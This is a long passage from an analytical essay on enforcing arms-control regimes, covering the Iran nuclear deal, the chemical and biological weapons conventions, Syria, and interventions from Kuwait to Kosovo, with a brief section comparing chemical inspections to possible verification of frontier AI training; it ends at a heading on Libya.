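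In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran would enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that weapons designers prefer, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material, and give inspectors wider access. In exchange, the UN sanctions would end.

The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal had to plan for the possibility that Iran would cheat and Russia or China would protect it, so they reversed the effect of the veto. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western power could bring the sanctions back and neither Russia nor China could stop it. Both accepted this in advance, for ten years. It is about as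 close as the Council has come to Baruch's idea of automatic punishment that no veto can block, though it applied only to a single third state.

The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran gradually exceeded the agreement's limits from 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on 28 August 2025. In September, only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

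Russia and China called this void. They argued that the three European states had not followed the agreement's dispute procedure and had not met their own commitments under it. Western governments applied the sanctions, while Russia and China said they had no duty to. Governments had read the same resolution in opposite ways, as they had the UN Charter over Goa. The drafters had removed the veto over the decision to impose sanctions, but they could not make an unwilling great power apply them.

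### Force without collective authority

Some governments acted without waiting for the Security Council. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel, which was outside the treaty and widely believed to have nuclear weapons, said it had acted in self-defence. Iraq was a party to the treaty and accepted inspections. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards, but it imposed no penalty.

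The raid delayed one route to a bomb but probably strengthened Iraq's desire for one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that Saddam Hussein's government had been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack and set up a determined secret programme after it. The agency's inspectors missed that programme, which is also evidence against relying on safeguards alone.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. The board's finding did not authorize the use of force, and the agency's director general said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The United States had voted for the Security Council resolution condemning Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but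 it would have vetoed any resolution condemning the 2025 attack, in which it had taken part.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, again without the Council's authority, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire in April, but the first talks afterwards, in Islamabad, ended without an agreement on Iran's enrichment.

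In Bull's terms, two governments had appointed themselves as the police. Russia and China denounced them but did not fight, and the order between the great powers survived, much as it had after Goa. The attacks did more harm to the inspections. Bombs can destroy centrifuges, but an attacker still needs someone on the ground to find out what has become of the uranium, and after the attacks Iran had less reason to allow inspections.

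### Rules for the weak

Governments without nuclear weapons objected to the treaty from the start. Documents from the National Security Archive show Brazilian officials calling it an "affront" to their sovereignty and Italians complaining of second-class status. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option open with China and Pakistan as neighbors. Australia's prime minister was unwilling to forgo nuclear weapons for 25 years without knowing how his region would change.

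The record since then supports much of their complaint. The nuclear states have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons, and the last limits on the two largest arsenals have lapsed. They have also made exceptions for friendly states. Once the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, it tolerated the Pakistani bomb programme. Maddux and Macdonald quote Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, telling Pakistan's Chinese backers in early 1980 that Washington would "set that aside for the time being". In 2008 the exporters' group, which had formed in response to India's test, exempted India from its main rule.

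Defenders of the treaty can accept all this and still think the world is better off with it. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought as many as fifteen countries had incentives to build the bomb. Only five have done so since, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Israel probably had its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty's record is probably slightly better still. Membership grew from 57 states at the end of 1970 to 191, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021), who also list the treaty's failures, including secret programmes in Iraq and Iran.

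It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Etel Solingen gives more weight to domestic politics, since leaders who stake their survival on trade and foreign investment have little use for a bomb that would deprive them of both. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier statistical studies had not found. Both claims can be true, because a government with weak reasons to want the bomb is also the easiest to dissuade.

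The best reply to the charge that the treaty is unfair is that a country without nuclear weapons usually has more to fear from its neighbours than from the five states the treaty allows to have them. In 1968 Pakistan would not join because India would not, and Argentina and Chile held back because of Brazil. A rule that kept nuclear weapons from all of these countries would have made each safer, even though it left the American arsenal intact. Brazil and Argentina eventually came to this view. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and both joined the treaty later in the decade.

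This reply is weaker for a country that mainly fears a powerful state. North Korea left the treaty, built the bomb and has not suffered an attack like those on Iran, which had no bomb. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia in the 1990s, in return for assurances that Russia later broke. The Quincy Institute argues that a three-way arms race among the United States, Russia and China would give many more states a reason to arm. If several of them did so at once, there might be too many for the great powers to coerce, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, even if the great powers wanted to stop them.

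## Inspection and punishment under the bans on chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid every member, including the United States, Russia and China, to have these weapons, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and denies them to everyone else. The biological convention has no inspectors, but the chemical convention sends them into army depots and private factories. In Syria, the chemical convention's members also tried to identify and punish those who had broken the ban.

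### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a draft treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. That November, President Nixon ended the American programme and endorsed the aims of the British draft. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when the two superpowers negotiated the final text. They dropped Britain's provisions for on-site verification and its ban on research. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask it for an explanation or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto.

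At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. It grew to include 40 to 50 research and production sites, many of them belonging to a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several plants were kept ready to produce thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order.

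American deception may have encouraged this. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, and they stopped only in mid-1971. Leitenberg found nothing in the Soviet documents to show whether the story affected policy, while FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Because the treaty had no inspectors, those officials had no good way to find out that they were wrong.

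Outsiders learned about the Soviet programme mostly by accident and from defectors. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the whole system. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990, that senior Soviet officials met that summer to draft a reply, and that on 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

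Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, and that September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Its negotiators then spent three years arguing about the terms of access until the talks failed. According to Leitenberg, the three main military laboratories stayed closed, and nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether or when the programme ended.

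Nobody punished the Soviet Union for its biological weapons programme, the largest known violation of any arms treaty. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, always in private. They were also negotiating German unification and deep arms cuts with Mikhail Gorbachev, and probably did not want to weaken him. No government used the Biological Weapons Convention's procedure for complaints to the Security Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

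### Why the biological protocol failed

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, had a text under which governments would declare certain laboratories, receive visits and submit to an investigation if another member accused them. Pearson, Dando and Sims note in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part accepted the text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July that year the American delegate, Donald Mahley, announced that his government would not support it "even with changes", and the talks collapsed.

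Mahley's reasons, set out in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), rest on a comparison with chemical weapons. The ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so factories that make them need special equipment that inspectors can recognise, and for economic reasons there are few such factories. Inspectors can visit all of them, and a government's failure to declare one is itself suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be converted to weapons work. The United States had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see only a small fraction of the sites, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat. Mahley thought that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not reliably show whether a country was cheating, and that inspectors might learn companies' trade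 secrets or details of American defences against biological attack.

Mahley was probably right that visits could not prove a country innocent. The protocol's supporters wanted only to make a government that was considering cheating less sure of getting away with it. The Soviet case supports their argument, since a few visits in 1991 were enough to deepen suspicion about a programme of that size. Washington may also have cared more about keeping its biodefence work secret than Mahley's statement suggests. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials called this defensive research, but foreign inspectors might not have agreed.

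*BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that the United States was the only country at the session to refuse the text. It also quotes a former Clinton adviser as saying that Clinton's administration would have embraced it. The other countries may have been less united than they appeared. The Acronym Institute reported that diplomats suspected some delegations had rushed to praise the text because they expected the Americans to kill it. A quarter of a century later, members are still discussing verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists it among seven subjects on which a working group must report before a conference in 2027, with five days of negotiation left.

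### How the chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Israel signed but has not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

Each government first declares any chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle or could make dangerous chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules, or lists, by how toxic they are, whether armies have used them, and how useful they are to industry. Schedule 1 contains sarin and other agents with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers ingredients with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas that killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War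 and is now used to make plastics. Governments must also declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, because their equipment might be adapted to make weapons.

Routine inspections then check the declarations. At weapons depots, inspectors counted the munitions and stayed to watch their destruction. At factories, they compare the equipment and records with what the government declared and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days, while most other plants get five days' notice and a one-day visit. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025, including 11 Schedule 1 facilities and 130 general chemical plants.

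The third tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government gets twelve hours' notice before the team lands. Under a practice called managed access, it may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the team sees, but it must give the team some access to the site within 108 hours of the landing. The OPCW's Executive Council, whose 41 seats rotate among members, can stop an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote to do so within twelve hours. The negotiators made inspection the default, as the drafters of the Iran deal later did with sanctions, so no great power can block an inspection of itself or a friend.

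As far as the public record shows, no member has requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes an accusation risks revealing how it got its information. If the team finds nothing, perhaps because the accused had four or five days to clean up, the accused can claim innocence and answer with a challenge of its own. Defenders say the procedure deters cheating even if nobody uses it. That is hard to test, and a threat that nobody has carried out in almost thirty years probably deters less than it used to.

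The record on declared weapons is much better. The United States destroyed its last chemical munition on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its supervision at 72,304 tonnes, all that members had declared by then. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of this and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both missed the convention's final deadline of 2012, but the other members voted 101 to 1 to let them continue under closer reporting. The vote against came from Iran, where thousands of veterans still suffered from Iraqi gas attacks.

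### What the United States would let inspectors do

Private companies own most of the plants that the OPCW visits. American chemical manufacturers supported the convention, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and they helped to design inspections they could accept. Even so, the Senate attached a long list of conditions when it approved the convention. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act only in October 1998, and inspectors first entered an American commercial plant in 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

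Some of the American rules apply ordinary domestic law to foreign visitors. If an owner refuses entry, officials must get a warrant from a judge, and for a challenge inspection it must be a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The warrant rule is compatible with the convention, which allows for constitutional limits on searches. Companies can also sue the American government if an inspector leaks their secrets.

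The act also forbids anyone to send samples from an American site to a laboratory abroad, although the convention provides for analysis in accredited laboratories outside the inspected country. And it lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security, a right the convention gives no government. With such a right, the Soviet Union could have kept everyone out of Biopreparat in 1990.

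The United States accepted regular visits to private factories, which are quite intrusive by any historical standard, but reserved the final decision on difficult cases for its president. It thereby wrote into national law the veto that Baruch had wanted to abolish. The refusal clause has mattered little so far because nobody has demanded the sort of inspection a president would want to refuse. Its main harm is probably the example it sets for other governments.

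### Syria joins, and cheats

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed some 1,400 people by the American count. Barack Obama threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's protector, proposed an alternative, and on 14 September John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov agreed in Geneva on a framework under which Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons on a very fast schedule. The Security Council endorsed the framework unanimously.

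Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By 23 June 2014, Danish and Norwegian ships had removed the last of those due to leave the country, with Russian and Chinese warships among their escorts. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The United States and Russia, though rivals, had jointly compelled a third state to disarm in the middle of a civil war. This required both the American threat of air strikes and Russian pressure, and Russia had its own reason to help because the deal spared its ally those strikes.

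But the government of Bashar al-Assad had hidden part of its stock. It also began dropping chlorine, an industrial chemical that it did not have to surrender but could not lawfully use as a weapon. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2016 the investigators blamed Assad's forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack. Russia still voted that November to extend their work for a year.

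Russia's attitude changed when punishment was proposed. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on the findings. In April sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in October the investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the site and had relied on evidence from Assad's opponents. It vetoed proposals to renew the investigation on 24 October, 16 November and 17 November. The last, from Japan, would have extended it by only thirty days. The investigation then closed.

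### Why agreement stopped short of blame

Russia and the United States agreed that nobody should use sarin and that inspectors should look for it. For two years they also agreed that somebody should identify the users. Each agreement held as long as it was unclear how it would affect a particular government. Russian forces had been fighting for Assad since September 2015, so by 2017 a finding against his government also reflected badly on Russia's war in Syria.

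The 2013 settlement had postponed this disagreement. In its resolution, the Security Council warned Syria that it would face measures if it failed to comply, but left those measures to a further vote, which Russia could veto. Members of the convention can restrict a violator's rights and recommend collective measures, but they must take the most serious cases to the Council, where the same veto applies.

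Russia could also say that its rivals might treat a verdict against Syria as permission to attack. American missiles hit a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, before any international body had reported on it. The United States, Britain and France struck again on 14 April 2018, a week after an attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. It also questions the choice of a research centre at Barzah as a target, since OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017 and found no violation. Demanding an inspection would have tested the procedure, but Syria was already obstructing inspectors and could have used the delay to move any banned material it had.

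In June 2018 the convention's members got around the veto by voting 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to authorise the OPCW itself to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Lewik's *The Conference of the States Parties* reproduces the rule that allowed this, under which two-thirds of those voting can decide for all if members cannot agree. The OPCW's team has since blamed Assad's forces for several attacks, including two with sarin in 2017, years after inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stock. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's vote in the organisation.

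| Decision | Who takes it | Can one great power block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a declared plant | OPCW staff, within an agreed budget | No |
| Challenge inspection | Any member, unless 31 of the 41 Council members object | No |
| Naming the user of a chemical weapon in Syria | OPCW staff, since 2018 | No |
| Suspending a member's voting rights | Two-thirds of members voting | No |
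| UN sanctions or force | UN Security Council | Yes, any permanent member |

Losing Syria's vote at the OPCW in The Hague did Assad little harm and did not make him open his chemical weapons stores. They were opened only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. *Chemical Security Is National Security*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that the new government invited the inspectors back and has handed over more than 100,000 documents. It also reports that inspectors confirmed in May 2026 the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden. In August the Syrians destroyed 42 of these under supervision, and Syria has since regained its rights in the organisation. In March the OPCW was still trying to resolve 19 of 26 known gaps in Syria's declarations, and more than 100 places may have been part of the programme. When an OPCW team went to an army base to examine 75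 suspicious cylinders, it learned that someone had already sent them to a scrapyard.

The members have done less to punish a great power. Britain accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018 and of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies both accusations. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the Salisbury poison, but the organisation had no mandate to say who had used it. Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian officials, and in 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council. Ukraine says that Russian troops use riot-control gas in combat, which the convention forbids, and in July 2025 it asked for an investigating team like the one for Syria, according to CBW Magazine (2025). Britain was still calling for one late in 2026, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the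 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia has no veto over such a decision, so the delay must come from other members' caution.

### Shared purpose, or weapons nobody needed

A solidarist can point out that the chemical weapons ban, unlike the nuclear one, binds powerful states. The two largest possessors destroyed all their declared stocks while an international body monitored them. Other states also helped pay for a goal they shared. *Milestone along the way to disarmament*, from the German Federal Foreign Office, reports that Germany, which had no chemical weapons of its own, gave more than 350 million euros to help destroy stocks in Russia and elsewhere. Thousands of companies that had done nothing wrong agreed to let foreign inspectors in. Pluralists would not have predicted much of this.

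Sceptics reply that the great powers gave up something they no longer wanted. *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (Nayan, 2023) quotes the American announcement of July 2023, which called the stockpile "obsolete". Gas is unreliable in the wind and does little to troops with masks and suits, and a state with nuclear weapons has other ways to deter an attack. In 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its old stock. Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which have reason to worry about a war for survival, stayed out of the convention. Assad joined under threat, then cheated because gas was useful to him against rebels and civilians who had no masks.

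The sceptics' account explains better than the solidarist one who kept the ban and who broke it, but it makes the outcome look too easy. The United States began producing a new type of nerve-gas shell in 1987, after a pause of eighteen years, and stopped only in 1990, as the Cold War ended. The generals still saw some value in the weapons at that point, and agreement with Moscow helped to remove it. Low value also does not guarantee compliance. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet leadership built an industry to produce similar weapons. Without inspectors, each government had to guess whether the other thought the weapons were worth having. The declining value of chemical weapons probably made disarmament acceptable to the great powers, and inspection allowed each to believe that the other was disarming.

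### Data centres and laboratories

Governments expect frontier AI, unlike chemical weapons, to become more useful militarily. If the sceptics are right about chemical weapons, a ban on a kind of AI that its owners badly want would resemble the Syrian case more than the American one.

The inspection methods may carry over better. Mahley's comparison suggests that this depends on whether dangerous work needs sites that are few and easy to recognise. Training a frontier model from scratch currently does, because it takes huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that draw as much power as a city. A large data centre missing from a government's declaration would raise the same question as an undeclared nerve-gas factory. Research on better training methods is more like biology, since a small team can do it almost anywhere and the same work may serve many purposes. Small teams can also adapt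 published models almost anywhere. Inspectors of data centres could therefore check a limit on large training runs, but they would learn much less about whether laboratories were finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. The limit would need to fall as those methods improved.

Chemical inspectors can partly protect trade secrets by running their portable analysers in a restricted mode, which compares a sample only with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and does not reveal what else the factory makes. Proposals for AI inspections include an equivalent that would show an inspector how much computing a training run had used without revealing the code or the data. Theft would be more serious in AI, because a thief who copied a model's weights onto a drive would have the finished product, while a chemical sample may reveal part of a recipe.

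Chemical manufacturers could support a ban on nerve gas because they sold fertiliser and plastics, and inspections disrupted their work for only a few days. AI companies would face limits on the product they most want to build, so they would be unlikely to lobby for those limits in the same way, although a company that feared a reckless competitor might. Governments would also be wary of inspections at sites that do both commercial and military work. The US Congress gave the president the right to refuse inspections of chemical plants. If it gave him the same right over data centres, he could keep inspectors out of the ones a rival most needed to see.

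## Collective force from Kuwait to Ukraine

The UN Security Council never agreed to punish Syria for gassing its own people, but in 1990 it authorized states to go to war against Iraq. The war over Kuwait is probably the best evidence solidarists have. Washington and Moscow both voted for force against a government that had broken the law, even though Moscow had armed it for years.

### Why the great powers agreed over Kuwait

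Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and within a week Saddam Hussein had declared it part of Iraq. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion on the day it happened, by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not taking part. On 6 August it banned almost all trade with Iraq, and later that month it allowed navies to stop ships that broke the embargo. On 29 November it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave, and authorised the states that were helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if it had not. *Resolution 678* (1990) passed by twelve votes to two, with Cuba and Yemen voting against and China abstaining.

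The Soviet Union had a friendship treaty with Iraq and thousands of specialists working there. But Mikhail Gorbachev needed Western credit and Western cooperation over Germany and arms cuts, and he seems to have believed that the UN Charter could at last work as intended. His diplomats asked for a text that avoided the word "force" and left time for negotiation, which is why Resolution 678 contains a euphemism and a deadline. Gorbachev was still trying to arrange an Iraqi withdrawal just before the ground war began.

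China condemned the invasion and supported the embargo, but it opposed on principle the use of force by outsiders. It also wanted to end the isolation that had followed its killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Abstaining let it keep to that principle without angering Washington. The next day President George H. W. Bush received China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, at the White House, although the United States had officially suspended high-level contacts after the killings.

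Smaller states had less to bargain with. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's ambassador that his vote would be the most expensive he ever cast, and the United States soon cut its aid to Yemen. Belief in the law, calculation and some coercion all contributed to the majority.

The facts were also unusually clear. Iraq had annexed Kuwait, a fellow UN member, and its army was plainly on Kuwaiti territory. Governments therefore agreed on who had broken the law, which Bull had thought necessary for enforcement. The rule they enforced, that a state may not annex its neighbour, is perhaps the most basic rule of coexistence, so a pluralist can approve of the war. The war showed that rivals can jointly enforce a pluralist rule, but not that they share a larger purpose.

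American-led forces from more than thirty countries began bombing on 17 January and later drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a hundred-hour ground campaign. Bush then halted the offensive, leaving Saddam in power. He and Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, later wrote that occupying Iraq would have exceeded the UN mandate and broken up the coalition.

Many Iraqis suffered because of this restraint. Bush had publicly encouraged them to overthrow Saddam, but when Shia and Kurdish rebels tried in March, the coalition did not stop the Iraqi army from killing tens of thousands of people. In April the Council demanded an end to the repression, and Western troops set up a protected zone for Kurds in the north. Western governments claimed that this demand gave them enough authority, although the Council had not invoked its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the Charter.

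### Disarming Iraq, and falling out over it

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 intruded much further into Iraq's affairs than the war aim had. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission could inspect any site it chose, and the embargo would stay until Iraq had complied. Iraq accepted these terms in writing, but only after losing a war. The terms resembled the compulsory inspection Baruch had wanted in 1946, but applied to a single defeated country.

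Iraqi officials lied to the inspectors for years. In September 1991 soldiers trapped one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors had found documents about the secret nuclear programme. Until 1995 Iraq denied having made biological weapons. Even so, the inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, and by most accounts they got rid of more banned weapons than the bombing had.

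The permanent members stopped agreeing on the embargo before it ended. By the mid-1990s Russia, France and China wanted to trade with Iraq again, and ordinary Iraqis were suffering badly. But the embargo had no end date, so the United States and Britain could keep it in place by vetoing any attempt to lift it. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons, which left Saddam with little reason to cooperate.

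In October 1998 Iraq ended all cooperation with the Special Commission. That December, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq from the air for four days without a new Security Council vote, arguing that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London, and the commission's inspectors never returned to Iraq. Weeks after the bombing, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, as Iraq had long complained.

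In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm, and a new team of inspectors went in. But its members disagreed about what would happen if Iraq failed to comply. Britain argued that a further violation would revive the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. France, Russia and China declared when they voted that the new resolution allowed no automatic use of force.

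The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a resolution that would settle the matter, but abandoned it on 17 March 2003 because they lacked the votes and faced a French veto. The invasion began three days later. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, had told the Council that they needed months more. Searchers later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

The great powers had agreed on the rule, the inspectors and even the wording of the final warning, but they disagreed about who could decide when to use force. The United States and Britain claimed to be upholding the Security Council's authority, although most of its members did not support the war.

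### Kosovo and the argument for acting anyway

NATO had already gone to war without the Council's permission in 1999. In 1998 Serbian forces fought separatist rebels in Kosovo, a Yugoslav province with an Albanian majority, and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The Council passed three resolutions under Chapter VII, but Russia and China made clear that they would veto any authorisation of force. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999, until Serbian forces withdrew.

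Russia called a meeting of the Council on the first day. *Unilateral Humanitarian Intervention and International Law* (Wheeler, 2003) reports that the Russian ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, argued that states could fight violations of the law only "with clean hands and only on the solid basis of the law". He did not defend what Serbian forces had done. India said that no group of countries, however powerful, could give itself the right to attack others. Russia, China and India suspected that the West was reviving the old "standard of civilisation", which Europeans had once used to decide which peoples deserved the protection of the rules. Many governments also concluded that military strength would protect them better than the Charter.

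Some Western lawyers shared part of this worry. In *Forcible Humanitarian Countermeasures in the World Community?*, Antonio Cassese concluded that the Charter always puts peace above human rights when the two conflict, whether one likes it or not. He feared that once powerful states had acted outside the Charter without censure, they would do so again.

NATO governments did not say that they were breaking the law for a good cause. Britain made the fullest legal argument, that states could use limited force to avert an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe, in support of purposes the Council had already laid down. It cited the protected zone in northern Iraq as a precedent. Wheeler, who largely sympathises with the intervention, rejects that precedent because the allies had relied on a different argument in 1991 and other states' silence does not amount to accepting a new rule.

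On 26 March the Council rejected a Russian draft demanding an end to the bombing, by twelve votes to three. Supporters of the war often cite this as approval after the fact. Wheeler warns against reading much into it, since five of the twelve were NATO members and few of the others spoke in NATO's favour. NATO could have asked the General Assembly to recommend military action by a two-thirds majority. Britain said the Assembly lacked the legal power, but Wheeler thinks the allies also doubted they would win the vote.

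### Wheeler and Jackson answer each other

Wheeler argues in *Saving Strangers* (2000) that states came to see humanitarian intervention as more legitimate during the 1990s. *Was NATO's Intervention in Kosovo in 1999 'Just'?* (Wise 2013) summarises his four conditions for intervening. There must be a supreme humanitarian emergency, and force must be the last resort, proportionate to the threat and very likely to leave the victims better off. Wheeler does not require the Security Council's permission in such an emergency. He does not require pure motives either, because states rarely risk their soldiers' lives unless their own security is also involved.

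The 2003 invasion of Iraq fails Wheeler's first condition because Saddam's largest massacres, of Kurds in 1988 and of rebels in 1991, were long over. Kosovo is harder to judge. Wise thinks that negotiations had arguably been exhausted, but that NATO's means were disproportionate. Its aircraft struck electricity supplies in Serbia and killed hundreds of civilians, and some 800,000 people fled Kosovo during the bombing. Defenders of the intervention reply that Serbian forces drove the refugees out and that most returned within weeks of the war's end. Judging the intervention therefore depends on an unknown, how many people Serbian forces would have expelled without the bombing.

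Robert Jackson thought the intervention reckless. In a passage quoted in *Humanitarian responsibilities and interventionist claims in international society* (Bellamy, 2003), he ranked "the stability of international society, especially the unity of the great powers" far above the protection of minorities in Yugoslavia or anywhere else, if states had to choose. He did not want governments to ignore cruelty, and he had no objection in principle to diplomatic and economic pressure. Such pressure limits a state's freedom of action, as many things do, but invading or bombing a state overrides its sovereignty.

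Jackson's defence of non-intervention also has a moral basis. Lu (2001) explains in her review of *The Global Covenant* that Jackson, who had studied African politics, saw the legal equality of former colonies as an achievement. Europeans had justified colonial rule by claiming that it improved the people they ruled, and he distrusted any doctrine that would again let strong states decide when weak ones had forfeited their independence. On this view, a people must be free of outside rule before it can govern itself.

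Lu answers with the example of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, when Tutsis begged a Western camera crew to save them. She finds it hard to see how rescuing them would have been paternalistic. If non-intervention exists to protect human freedom, it plainly failed the Tutsis.

Rwanda is a stronger objection to Jackson's insistence on a government's consent than to his concern for great-power unity. He put that unity first only where states have to choose between it and another aim, and in Rwanda they did not. No permanent member was prepared to fight for the killers, so the Council could have sent a large force without endangering relations among the great powers, but most governments did not want to risk their soldiers.

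In Kosovo the choice was more real. Wheeler replies to Jackson that NATO could protect people there without upsetting international order, because Western power was so dominant that NATO could fight Yugoslavia without risking war with Russia. He was mostly right about 1999, although Russian troops raced NATO to Pristina airport that June and a British general refused an American order to block the runways. But the argument works only against a weak opponent with a weak protector. Russia and China have since grown stronger, so the same intervention would carry more risk today, and Wheeler's four conditions include no test of how other great powers will react.

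Wheeler himself saw that the precedent might lead Russia and China to accept fewer restraints on their own use of force. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo when he annexed Crimea in 2014. On the morning he invaded Ukraine in 2022, he listed Belgrade, Iraq, Libya and Syria as places where the West had ignored the law. He would very likely have attacked Ukraine anyway, but the precedents made it harder for Western governments to persuade other countries that they objected to law-breaking itself.

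### Libya, and what it did to the votes on Syria

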